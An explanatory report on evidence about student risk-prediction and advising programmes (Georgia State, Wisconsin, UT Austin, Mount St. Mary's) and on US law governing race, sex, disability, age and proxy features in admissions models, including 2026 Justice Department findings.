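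After six years, 70% of each group had graduated. Georgia State was the only university where the extra advising clearly raised the graduation rate. In the table, "control" is the percentage of students with ordinary advising who graduated, and "effect" is how many percentage points higher or lower the rate was for students assigned the extra advising. An asterisk marks effects the evaluators counted as statistically significant.

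| Students | All 11 universities: control | All 11: effect | Georgia State: control | Georgia State: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the trial | 70% | 0 | 61% | +7* |
| Low-income | 69% | less than +1 | 60% | +8* |
| First-in-family | 69% | −1 | 61% | +6 |
| Underrepresented minority | 64% | +1 | 59% | +6 |
| Black | 58% | +3 | 55% | +15* |
| Not Black | – | – | 68% | +1 |

With ordinary advising, the graduation rate for Black students in the Georgia State trial was 13 percentage points lower than for other students. With the extra advising, the two rates were almost the same, at 70% and 69%.

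Luck could explain part of the Georgia State result. The evaluators tested two outcomes at each of the 11 universities and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With 22 tests, about two would be significant even if the advising did nothing, and two were. At Georgia State, a larger share of students graduated, and at the University of California, Riverside, a smaller share had graduated or were still enrolled. But Georgia State was the only university to continue the advising for six years, while the others stopped after three, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one among its Black students only about twice in a thousand trials. The effect there is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 15 points. About a third of the Black students in the trial were at Georgia State, so the 3-point estimate for all 11 universities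 is no evidence that Black students gained at the other ten.

Georgia State did not use race in its alert models. Ithaka S+R says the alerts identified students who were veering off path according to historical data, and its description of them does not mention income. Low income and first-in-family status determined who could join the trial, which is separate from who set off an alert. Iowa State, another of the 11, added low-income status to its EAB software after learning from the project that it was a key predictor of success.

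The race-blind system still led to more contact with Black students. Over four years, Black students in the advised group averaged 22.5 advising contacts that they had not requested, compared with 20.4 for other students in the group. Ithaka S+R suggests that this extra attention partly explains why Black students benefited. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because other students had about nine-tenths as much contact and gained almost nothing.

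The other universities often delivered a weaker version of the plan. Eight of the 11 assigned students a new adviser but kept the existing one, and students tended to go to the adviser they already had. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the project, and at six, staff left and caseloads grew. *Proactive Advising*, a summary by the University Innovation Alliance, which organised the trial, reports positive results on five campuses after three years, with significant results at the three that followed the plan most closely. By the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant gain. Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, judged the study well conducted in its review, *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*.

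MAAPS tested a package of advising, so it can't isolate the effect of a flag. Georgia State's control group also had advisers who used data to decide whom to contact, though less intensively. The advised group mostly gained more of an adviser's time.

### The high-risk label in Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's school system provides a closer test of the effect of the label itself, though on pupils aged roughly 10 to 14. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a score estimating each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The model that produced the scores used more than 40 features, including race, gender, family income and test scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it with data on more than 200,000 pupils in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

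The risk scores separated pupils well. About 97% of pupils labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The scores also overstated risk more for white pupils than for others, so a school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk could reach a white pupil before an equally at-risk pupil of another race.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the label's effect by comparing pupils just above and just below the system's cutoff. A pupil got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils close to the cutoff are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there would be an effect of the label. They estimated that changing a pupil's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval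 from −2 to +12.

That range includes both no effect and a worthwhile gain, and it makes a large net harm unlikely, at least for pupils near the cutoff. If the label discouraged some pupils, the help that others received probably made up for it. But some pupils could still have been worse off, and the average doesn't measure the effect on pupils far below the cutoff.

The effect may be small partly because the label came with no particular help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. About two-thirds of districts regularly logged on to see the scores.

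Randomised trials in other US schools have had similar results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a 2014 trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, in which about half the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also showed a fall in course failures. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

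### Whether schools needed individual scores

Perdomo and colleagues then questioned whether Wisconsin needed to score individual pupils. They separated facts about a pupil, such as test scores, absences, race and gender, from facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and social make-up. A model that used both kinds of facts identified only slightly more of the pupils who would drop out than one that used only the school and district facts. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated that pupils in the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

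The researchers argue that the state could have used school and district information alone to choose whom to help, with at least as much effect on graduation. Their argument depends on help working about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helps pupils with a specific problem, such as missed classes, individual data are more useful because a school needs to know who has that problem.

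Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at the level of schools or districts is also "much more actionable". A state can send money and staff to a struggling school without deciding which of its pupils are likely to fail. This approach doesn't use a pupil's own race, but it still uses the percentage of a school's pupils who are not white.

The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. The result is even less certain to hold for a single university, which has no districts to compare. A university could look for courses or departments that lose unusually many students, but the Wisconsin data can't show whether this would work as well as scoring individuals.

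### A support programme at the University of Texas at Austin

The University of Texas at Austin used family background to direct help towards students before they arrived. The journalist Paul Tough described the system in "Who Gets to Graduate?", a 2014 article in the New York Times Magazine. The university's model used 14 variables, including family income, parents' education, class rank and SAT scores, to predict each new student's chance of graduating within four years. In 2013 it gave about 1,200 students a chance below 40%, and the university offered them extra support.

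The largest of the support programmes, the University Leadership Network, takes about 500 new students a year. Smith (2017), in *Innovating for student success*, reports that their average household income was below $60,000 and that 67.8% were first-in-family. Each student could earn $5,000 a year, in monthly instalments of $500, and had free tutoring, a peer mentor and a place in a small first-year learning community. In return, students attended weekly leadership talks, did community service and later took internships or similar placements.

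The university also tried to prevent stigma. According to Tough, its policy was to tell students it had chosen them because it was confident they would succeed, and not to mention its fear that they would fail.

The programme's results look good but are hard to interpret. UT Austin's *University Leadership Network* reports that the university expected only 33% of the first group to graduate in four years, and that more than half did. There was no control group, so the only comparison is with a prediction based on earlier students. Graduation rates were also rising across the university, from 51% in 2011 to 61% in 2016, after it redesigned orientation and put all first-year students into small groups. A model fitted to earlier students would have underestimated the whole class's graduation rate, so the gap between the predicted and actual rates probably overstates the programme's effect.

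Later figures have the same weakness. UT Austin (2019) reports that the four-year graduation rate for first-in-family students rose from 43.2% in 2014 to 60.1% in 2019, and that the rate for low-income students rose by a similar amount. Those increases reflect everything the university did, as well as any change in who enrolled. MAAPS found no significant effect at the university, but the analysis included only 370 of its students, and MAAPS advising did not come with a scholarship.

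### Mount St. Mary's University

Mount St. Mary's, a Catholic university in Maryland, planned to use information about new students to get some of them to leave. *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal of 20-25*, a report in the student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, quotes emails about a survey that first-year students took at orientation in August 2015. The survey's introduction described it as a tool for self-discovery with "no wrong answers". The night before, President Simon Newman had told the provost that the short-term goal was for 20 to 25 people to leave by 25 September.

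On that date the university would count its students for the federal government, and anyone who left earlier would not count as a dropout. Suppose 100 students in a class of 400 will leave during the year, which makes the retention rate 75%. If 22 of them leave before the count, the rate becomes 300 out of 378, or 79%, although no more students have stayed. Newman expected a similar improvement of 4 to 5%.

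Greg Murry, who ran the first-year course in which students took the survey, objected that the university might remove people who would have succeeded. According to Murry, Newman answered, "there will be some collateral damage", and compared the students to bunnies that had to be drowned. Staff supplied no names before the deadline, so the plan failed.

The board of Mount St. Mary's University said instead, in its *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees*, that the programme was meant to find and help at-risk students in their first six weeks, with a conversation about leaving and a tuition refund only if necessary. Newman denied that the goal was ever to "kick out" students who were doing badly. The email about having 20 to 25 people leave by a set date is hard to reconcile with either statement. The provost, who had criticised the plan, resigned at Newman's request, according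 to CBS News' *School's President Apologizes, Stays; Provost Resigns*. Newman resigned on 29 February 2016, as Scott (2016) reports in *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*.

The survey may also have collected protected information. SL (2016), in *More About Mount St. Mary's*, a blog post critical of the university, says the survey asked about learning disabilities and depression. If so, an honest answer about a disability could have helped put a student on the list. The emails describe a survey rather than a statistical model, but a university could misuse a retention model's scores in the same way.

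### How advisers and students respond to a risk score

Giving advisers a risk score may not change what happens to students. In a randomised experiment published in 2022, a team led by Sanne Plak gave some student counsellors at a large Dutch university information about which first-year students were at risk. The predictions were accurate, but the students did not drop out less often or earn more credits. Advisers can also disregard scores that conflict with their own judgment or priorities, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* suggests frontline staff in general may do.

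Students who received the extra advising in MAAPS rated it well, with an average satisfaction of 4.1 in 2019, compared with 3.7 in the control group. They also reported more support and contact from advisers. However, only 7.9% of students answered that year's survey, and women and high-performing students were more likely to respond. At Georgia State, Black students rated their advising about the same as others did.

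Some students did not want the help. At four MAAPS universities, fewer students than expected responded to advisers' messages, and some universities blocked students from registering for courses until they came to a meeting. Blocking registration makes the help compulsory, even for students who do not need it.

There is limited evidence on whether alerts lead advisers to steer students towards easier subjects. Ithaka S+R found that 16% of Black students in the trial at Georgia State had a major in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) in spring 2020, the same share as other students. This is reassuring about a race-blind alert system, but it doesn't rule out steering. Advisers might have moved students of every race out of STEM, or Black students might have been more likely than others to start in STEM and then leave. A better test would compare students' first and later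 majors, with and without alerts.

Evidence on stigma comes mainly from interviews. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Christopher Lyons, a Black high school graduate, said the system made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less". Kennise Perry, who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, said the label denied students a chance. Both were reacting to learning that the system existed, and their comments don't show how often schools told pupils their scores or whether the labels affected pupils' work.

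*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues more broadly that dropout prediction, even when accurate, continues a long history of stigmatising "the dropout". The Texas programme suggests that a university can avoid some of this stigma by not telling students their predicted risk, but then students can't challenge a wrong prediction.

### When a false alarm is a benefit

Tests of equal error rates count false alarms but don't measure their effect on students. A student at Texas who would have graduated on time anyway could gain up to $20,000 from a false alarm, while one at Mount St. Mary's could have lost a place at the university. A higher false-alarm rate for low-income students would therefore favour them at Texas and harm them at Mount St. Mary's. Differences in who gets flagged also don't show whether students were helped or harmed. Black students at Georgia State had more unsolicited contacts,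 which an audit might record as a disparity against them, but these students also benefited most.

Whether flagging does more good than harm also depends on how well the support works. Suppose a college flags 100 students, of whom 60 would leave without help, and its support keeps 5 of those 60 enrolled. The other 40 would have stayed without help. If they only have to read an email or attend a short meeting, the flags do more good than harm. But if being flagged leads several of them to give up a degree they would have completed, the harm may outweigh the benefit. If the support keeps nobody enrolled, even a small burden on the 40 makes the flags harmful overall.

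An adviser's next step may also depend on the features behind the score, and a flag based mainly on race or age gives the adviser little to act on. Gándara and Anahideh recommend training staff to look for obstacles such as inadequate course offerings instead of doubting students' abilities.

An unpaid bill is much easier to act on. Georgia State monitors students' accounts and automatically awards grants of up to $2,500 to clear balances that would force students to leave. In a separate evaluation, Ithaka S+R concluded that the grants helped students finish their degrees sooner.

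A university can't change a student's family background, but it can offset some of its effects. A scholarship can make up for a low income, and a mentor can explain some of what graduate parents often tell their children. Income and parental education are therefore easier to justify in a model that allocates money or mentoring than in one that prompts a conversation about changing subject.

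## Which attributes, and which stand-ins for them, does US law forbid in admissions?

Under US law, a college may not give weight to an applicant's race. Only some kinds of college may consider sex. A college generally can't ask about a disability before it makes an admission decision, and it can use age only in limited circumstances. No federal law protects applicants from unequal treatment because of household income or parental education. The law is least settled on whether a college may use a neutral feature, such as zip code, because it favours certain racial groups.

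The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public universities, and federal civil rights statutes bind any institution that takes federal money, including nearly every private college. Some states add their own rules. California, for example, bars its public universities from preferring applicants by race or sex. These laws apply whether a model or a human reader scores the applicants.

### Race

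In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that the University of Michigan's main undergraduate college used to score applicants. The scale ran to 150 points, and a score of 100 normally led to admission. Every Black, Hispanic or Native American applicant automatically got 20 points, while a perfect test score was worth 12. The Court objected that this bonus decided the outcome for nearly every minimally qualified applicant who received it, without anyone considering those applicants as individuals. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court let Michigan's law school keep weighing race as one factor when readers judged an applicant's whole file. For the next twenty years, an admissions office could consider race as long as it did not attach a fixed number to it.

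*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ruled out that option too. Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race when reviewing individual applicants, and the Court ruled against both. The majority found their educational goals too vague for a court to measure and objected that the programmes had no end date. It also held that the programmes relied on racial stereotypes, and that favouring some applicants for a limited number of places disadvantages others.

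The objection to stereotypes is the hardest one to answer when defending a predictive model. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that race can make forecasts of college grades more accurate, but a model that uses race applies to each applicant a pattern found among past students of the same race. The majority recognised only two other interests that have justified race-based government action, remedying specific, identified discrimination and preventing serious danger in prisons, and more accurate grade forecasts resemble neither. The opinion does not discuss algorithms or decide whether military academies may consider race, but a civilian college that used race in its admissions model would almost certainly lose in court.

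Applicants can still write about race. The Court said colleges may consider an applicant's account of "how race affected his or her life", as long as any credit is for something about that individual, such as the courage to overcome discrimination. It also warned that colleges may not use essays to rebuild the system it had just struck down: "What cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Essay-scoring software could therefore credit a story about facing racism as evidence of determination, but if it had learned to add points for the word "latina", it would be rewarding the applicant's race.

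Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses the attribute to fit the model but not to score applicants, is harder to classify as lawful or unlawful. Two applicants with the same record get the same score whatever their race, which supports the case that it is lawful. But race still influences the weights, and a rejected applicant could argue that the college picked those weights to help particular groups. No court appears to have decided whether the method is lawful.

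### Sex, disability and age

Public universities need what the Supreme Court calls an "exceedingly persuasive justification" to treat men and women differently. Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, also covers their admissions, except at a few historically single-sex colleges. In 2000 a federal judge rejected a University of Georgia formula that gave male applicants a small bonus to increase the number of men.

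Title IX exempts undergraduate admissions at private colleges. Such a college could give men extra points to balance a class when more women apply, or include sex in a model that predicts grades. The exemption does not cover graduate and professional schools, so a private university can be free to consider sex when admitting undergraduates but not law students.

Regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbid a college that takes federal money to ask applicants whether they have a disability. A college may ask if it is correcting past discrimination or trying to overcome its effects, but answering must be voluntary and the college must keep the answer confidential. After admission, colleges may ask in confidence about disabilities that may need accommodation. If an applicant mentions a disability in an essay, the college may not count it against them. A preference for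 disabled applicants is legally safer than one based on race or sex, because Section 504 protects only people with disabilities, and the Americans with Disabilities Act bars claims of discrimination for not having one.

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 protects people of every age, unlike the better-known employment law, which starts at 40. Its exceptions are wide. One lets a college use age where that is necessary to its normal operation, and the Education Department's regulations set four conditions:

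- The college uses age to measure or approximate some other characteristic.
- It must measure that characteristic to operate normally or to meet an objective set by law.
- Age is a reasonable approximation of it.
- Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

This legal test determines when an attribute may itself serve as a proxy. A college that used age to estimate academic preparation would fail the last condition, because it can look at the applicant's grades. A medical school that used age to predict how many years a graduate would practise could not measure that directly, but it would have to show that it could not operate normally without the estimate.

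A college may also rely on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it affects older applicants more. Under the regulations, the factor must have a direct and substantial relationship to the programme. For an engineering degree, the number of years since an applicant last studied mathematics might meet that standard, but the number of years since high school would be harder to defend.

### Household income and parental education

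In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the constitutional protection it gives race, so a public university needs only a rational reason to treat applicants differently by income. No federal civil rights statute covers income or parental education. A college can therefore favour first-in-family applicants, and a private college can instead prefer those who don't need financial aid.

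These two features become legally risky when someone claims that the college is using them to select by race.

### The test of discriminatory purpose

In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a sex-neutral state law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs, even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators knew the law would hurt women, but a challenger had to prove that the legislature adopted it "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it.

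Officials rarely state an unlawful purpose, so courts infer one from the circumstances. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) lists the evidence they consider, including how unequal the effects are, the events before the decision, any departure from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. If race was one motive, the institution can still win by proving it would have made the same decision regardless of race.

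A college that gives extra weight to low income because it wants more poor students may know that Black and Hispanic applicants will benefit more often, but under *Feeney* that knowledge alone does not make the preference unlawful. The method Zitzewitz simulated for UCLA is at the other extreme, because it weights each trait by how well it predicts race. Many real policies are between the two. A college may want more poor students and more Black students and choose a criterion that brings in both.

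Lawyers disagree about whether the second aim is unlawful. One side argues that a college with a fixed number of places can't seek more students of one race without seeking fewer of another. The other side distinguishes between pursuing diversity by applying the same rule to everyone and treating individuals differently by race. The second view has support even among justices who voted against Harvard. In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch cited evidence that Harvard could nearly match its existing racial mix by favouring poorer applicants and ending its preferences for the children of alumni, donors and staff.

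### The selective school cases

The main rulings since then concern public secondary schools. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its admissions tests in 2020 and reserved places for the top 1.5% of pupils at each middle school. For the remaining places, staff also considered whether an applicant was poor, was learning English or came from a middle school that had sent few pupils to Thomas Jefferson.

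Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*, an analysis by a law firm, reports that offers to Black and Hispanic students nearly quadrupled. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. Asian Americans had made up about 49% of applicants, so the effect on them looks different depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Asian American share | Apparent effect |
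|---|---|---|
| Offers under the old policy | 73% → 54% | A loss of 19 percentage points |
| Applicants under the new policy | 49% → 54% | Still more successful than average |

In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit used the second comparison. It held that the policy had no unequal effect on Asian Americans and that the parents had not proved a discriminatory purpose. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with Justices Alito and Thomas dissenting. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented the parents, Alito called the appeals court's ruling "indefensible". He objected that, on its reasoning, officials could deliberately discriminate against a successful group as long as the group remained more successful than others.

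The objection is strong. If a college openly set out to reduce the number of Asian American students, few people would excuse it on the grounds that Asian Americans still did better than average. But the old policy is not obviously a fair baseline either. If every change that reduces one group's share counts as harm to that group, a college could find it risky to correct even a badly designed test.

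A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and other courts have ruled differently. In February 2026 the Third Circuit revived a challenge to Philadelphia's selective high schools, which had favoured applicants from certain zip codes. According to Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*, the court found enough evidence of racial purpose and effect for a judge or jury to conclude that the zip codes were an unlawful proxy. The court did not decide whether Philadelphia's use of zip codes was unlawful, and its ruling does not prohibit every use of them.

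The Supreme Court has now taken up the disagreement, after turning away two similar cases since 2023 (Law360, *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*). On 19 October 2026, it accepted a case from Montgomery County, Maryland. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes how the county began considering the poverty level of applicants' schools when it chose pupils for selective middle schools, after which the Asian American share fell. The county later moved to a lottery. Pupils qualify for the lottery through their test results, but those at richer schools need higher scores. The Fourth Circuit dismissed the parents' case on the same grounds as in Fairfax County.

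In the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Roper, Kieser and colleagues ask the Supreme Court whether people who allege a racially discriminatory purpose must also show that the criteria had an unequal effect on their group. If the Court says no, the parents' case can proceed, but they will still have to prove the purpose. The same constitutional test applies to universities. Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination (2026), which is suing the University of California, Cornell and two other universities, says in a supporting brief that its own cases raise the issue. The Court will probably rule by the summer of 2027. Until then, a model that gives extra weight to school poverty for partly racial reasons is safer in Virginia, where the Fourth Circuit's rule applies, than in Pennsylvania.

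### What the Justice Department calls an unlawful proxy

The Justice Department issued guidance in July 2025 for everyone who receives federal money. In the department's view, a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if an institution designs or applies it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Its examples include requirements to show "lived experience" or "cultural competence", essay prompts that ask about obstacles and reward stories tied to race, and recruitment in places picked for their racial make-up. The department also advises against scholarships for "first-generation students" if the aim is to raise the participation of a racial group or of one sex.

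The guidance's focus on intention is close to the *Feeney* test, but what it implies about bad intent is more controversial. If wanting a more diverse class counts as bad intent, giving first-in-family status the same weight can be lawful at one college and unlawful at another, depending on why each college uses it. The guidance does not bind courts, and the Department calls its recommended practices non-binding suggestions.

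In February 2025 the Education Department sent colleges a letter saying, among other things, that they could not drop test requirements to change the racial mix of their students. A federal judge in Maryland struck the letter down in August 2025, and the department abandoned its appeal in January 2026.

### The 2026 findings against medical and law schools

In 2026 the Justice Department applied its theory to a series of professional schools. Its findings are government lawyers' conclusions, not court rulings. After issuing them, the Department tries to negotiate a settlement, and it can sue if the negotiations fail. A school may also lose federal funding.

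| School | Date of findings | What the Department treats as a route to race | Statistics it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA medicine | 6 May | Non-academic factors used to reach diversity goals | Average GPA of students admitted in 2024: Black 3.72, white 3.83, Asian American 3.84 |
| Yale medicine | 14 May | Adjustment for socioeconomic disadvantage; interviews that reveal race | Median MCAT score of students admitted for 2025: Black 518, Hispanic 517, white 524, Asian 524 |
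| Duke law | 6 August | First-in-family status, Pell grants, essays | Median LSAT score of students admitted in 2025: Black 166, Hispanic 171, white 173, Asian 173 |
| UCLA law | 1 October | Essay prompts designed to reveal race | Half of the Black students admitted in 2024–25 had LSAT scores no higher than those of 90% of admitted white students |

(The MCAT and LSAT are the standard admission tests for medical and law schools.)

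The Justice Department's main evidence for a proxy for race in its Yale letter, *United States' April 11, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), is a presentation on race-neutral methods to the Yale medical school's admissions committee. The presentation described how the University of California, Davis, medical school had doubled its adjustment for socioeconomic disadvantage and raised its admission figure for underrepresented minorities from 10.7% to 22.7%. The Department infers from Yale's numbers that Yale did something similar, but cites no document showing that it did. The Department also cites a diagram of applicant characteristics, including race, that Yale circulated to admissions staff after the Supreme Court's ruling.

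The Department also relies on Yale's statement to the Supreme Court that no race-neutral method would give it the diversity it needed. The Department says that racial differences in test scores stayed the same after the ruling, and treats this as proof of wilful disobedience. Balls and Strikes' *Trump DOJ* (2026), a critical commentary from the left, objects that this argument treats the mere presence of Black students as evidence of discrimination. Yale may also have been wrong about what race-neutral methods could achieve, as the Davis example suggests. The Department published median scores but not each race's share of the class, so outsiders can't see how much the class's racial makeup changed.

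At Duke, the alleged proxies are the family background features discussed above. The Justice Department's *United States' April 18, 2025 Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026) acknowledges that, under the law school's published policy, reviewers do not see data on race. But they were instructed to consider background factors such as first-in-family status when assessing weaker academic records, and the Department describes these factors as "commonly correlated with race". It also quotes a 2023 email suggesting that favouring applicants committed to the rule of law might help with "our diversity goals".

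The Duke admissions dean's objective for the year after the ruling was to keep developing "effective race-neutral admissions policies". The Department sees this as evidence of an intention to use race by other means, but an administrator trying to obey the ruling might write the same thing. A court would want to know whether the dean used "effective" to mean producing a strong class, more students from poor families or a particular racial mix.

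The Justice Department (2026) says that staff at UCLA's law school told prospective applicants how to reveal their race in essays, including at a "Diversity Admissions Open House". If staff then gave credit for race itself, the Supreme Court's warning about indirect means would apply. Inviting applicants to discuss race is not enough for the warning to apply, because the Court allowed colleges to consider what applicants write about it. Experts have criticised some of the Department's investigations and findings letters as lacking (Sanchez, 2026, *DOJ Accuses UCLA Law School of Discrimination in Admissions*).

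The universities have mostly replied in general terms. A spokesperson for UCLA's medical school told The Washington Times (2026) that its process was "based on merit" and that it was confident in its practices. Duke said it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law in a way consistent with its academic mission, according to ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). But Berkeley's law school disputed the similar findings it received in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *UC Berkeley Law discriminated in admissions, Trump administration finds* (2026). Duke law school's database of campus disputes lists the UCLA medical school case as in litigation in a federal district court and the Yale case as not in litigation.

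The Yale and Duke findings also cover students who started in 2023. The schools chose most of that class while *Grutter* still allowed them to consider race, before the Supreme Court's ruling that June. The later classes are better evidence of whether the schools obeyed the new rule.

### What admissions statistics can and can't show

Differences between racial groups in admitted students' average scores are weak evidence that a school considered race, because a race-blind process can produce them. Suppose a law school adds each applicant's LSAT score to a rating for essays and work experience, and admits everyone whose total passes the same cutoff. The ratings are unrelated to LSAT scores and have the same distribution in two groups, but group B's average LSAT score is 10 points below group A's. Both measures have a standard deviation of 10, and the cutoff is 20 points above group A's average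 total.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' average LSAT, relative to group A's | 0 | −10 |
| Share admitted | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| Admitted students' average LSAT, relative to group A's applicants | +13.2 | +7.5 |

The admitted students in group B score almost 6 points lower on average, although race played no part in the decision. Group B has more low scorers, who can pass the cutoff only with high ratings. Some rejected applicants in group A will also have higher LSAT scores than some admitted applicants in group B. The Department relies heavily on such comparisons.

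A regression is better evidence because it compares applicants with similar scores. A simple version is:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁ × LSAT + b₂ × GPA + g × race

Here p is the chance of admission, and race is 1 for applicants in one group and 0 for applicants in another. In the example above, applicants with the same LSAT score have the same chance in both groups, so g would be close to zero and the regression would show no discrimination. The Department did use this type of model at Duke, with LSAT scores, undergraduate grades and race. The Department reports that in 2025 a Black applicant was about 3.5 times as likely to get in as an Asian applicant with similar credentials, and that the preference had been larger before the ruling.

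But g also includes the effect of anything the regression omits that differs between the groups. Suppose that, among applicants with the same scores, a law school admits 15% of those who are first-in-family and 5% of the rest, whatever their race. If 60% of the Black applicants and 20% of the Asian applicants are first-in-family, the school admits 11% of the Black applicants and 7% of the Asian applicants. A regression that omits first-in-family status would make it look as if Black applicants were 1.6 times as likely as Asian applicants to be admitted because of race.

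With those shares, no first-in-family preference, however strong, could push the ratio above 3, because Black applicants are only three times as likely to qualify for it. A ratio of 3.5 would need another explanation as well. Duke's best answer to the Department would be to add the missing features to the regression and publish how g changes.

Adding features to a model can also hide discrimination. At the Harvard trial, the two sides' economists disagreed about whether to include the "personal rating" that staff gave applicants for traits such as courage and kindness. Asian American applicants received lower ratings on average. The regression showed a penalty for them without the rating, but the penalty largely disappeared when the rating was included. Including it would hide bias if staff had marked Asian Americans down unfairly, while leaving it out would show bias that did not exist if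 the ratings were accurate.

Statistics alone can't show whether a school is using a feature as a deliberate proxy for race. If a school favours first-in-family applicants purely to select by race, a regression that includes first-in-family status may find no remaining effect of race. A regression that omits it will find an effect, but a sincere effort to admit first-in-family students could produce the same result. The Department therefore needs evidence of why the school chose the feature, which is why so many pages of its letters discuss emails and presentations.

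The size of an effect is easy to misread when a report gives odds instead of probabilities. According to the Yale letter, a Black applicant had "as much as" 29 times the odds of getting an interview as an Asian applicant with similar credentials. If the Asian applicant had a 5% chance of an interview, the Black applicant would have a 60% chance, which is 12 times as high. If the Asian applicant's chance was 50%, the Black applicant's would be 97%, which is less than twice as high. At Berkeley's law school, according to The College Fix's *UC Berkeley Law discriminates against white, Asian students, Justice Department says*, the Justice Department found that Black applicants had 5.8 times the odds of admission of comparable white applicants in 2025. If a white applicant had a 20% chance of admission, a comparable Black applicant would have a 59% chance. A court would expect a good explanation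 for differences this large, but it would also expect to see the full model.

### The federal collection of admissions data

In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered a new national survey to reveal such differences. The Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS) collects from four-year colleges the number of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex, along with test scores, grades, family income and parental education. According to the National Law Review, the survey opened on 18 December 2025 and also covered the six previous years.

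Seventeen states sued in March 2026, calling the survey rushed and burdensome. On 3 April a federal judge in Boston, F. Dennis Saylor, blocked its enforcement against their public universities while the case continues. Insight Into Academia's *Federal Judge Expands Block on ED's Race Data Collection* reports that on 24 April he extended the order to six higher education associations and six private colleges, protecting more than 170 further institutions. The orders are preliminary, and colleges outside the case still had to comply, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

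Those colleges have been through a first round of reporting. *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 600 institutional research and effectiveness staff about that round. Garcia (2026) objects in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* that the figures leave out the unequal schooling behind them, such as high schools that offer no advanced courses.

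The survey data also leave out much of what colleges consider, such as essays and recommendations. They consist of counts and averages for groups, so they can reveal a gap in test scores but not why a college admitted anyone. Investigators need applicant-level records to run a full regression. The government sued Harvard for admissions information, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 2 November 2026 and left the government free to refile, according to *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now* (Quinn, 2026).

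### Six features in one admissions model

Suppose a college that takes federal money builds a model to predict first-year grades and uses the scores to rank applicants for its bachelor's degrees. The model's developers want to add six features.

| Feature | Public university | Private college |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sex | Forbidden in almost all cases | Allowed, because Title IX exempts these admissions |
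| Disability | May not ask, or count it against an applicant | The same |
| Age | Only if it meets the four conditions | The same |
| First-in-family status | Allowed, unless chosen to select by race | The same |
| Home zip code | Allowed, unless chosen to select by race | The same |

Accuracy does not change the answers in the first three rows. If women at a public university earn better grades than men with the same school record, a model that includes sex will predict grades more accurately, but the university still can't use that model to rank applicants. The university probably can't use age either, since it can measure academic preparation directly.

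For the last two features, the answer depends on why the college added them. If the developers include zip codes because they improve the forecast, without considering race, that is probably lawful, although the weights may absorb some of the effect of race. If they include zip codes to favour poor neighbourhoods, the *Feeney* test still protects them, but they should record that reason and consider whether household income would serve the purpose better. If they look up the racial make-up of each zip code and set the weights to match, they are using a stand-in for race, and their only possible defence is the Fourth Circuit's requirement of an unequal effect.

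A common method in machine learning falls between these cases. Developers often find that many versions of a model predict about equally well, as Tang and colleagues did when they built 6,912 of them. A college might compare the racial mix of the class each version would admit and pick the version with the smallest racial gaps. Every applicant would then face the same race-blind formula, but race would have influenced the choice of formula. The Justice Department's guidance could be read as forbidding this. The Fourth Circuit might allow it, and the Supreme Court has not addressed it.

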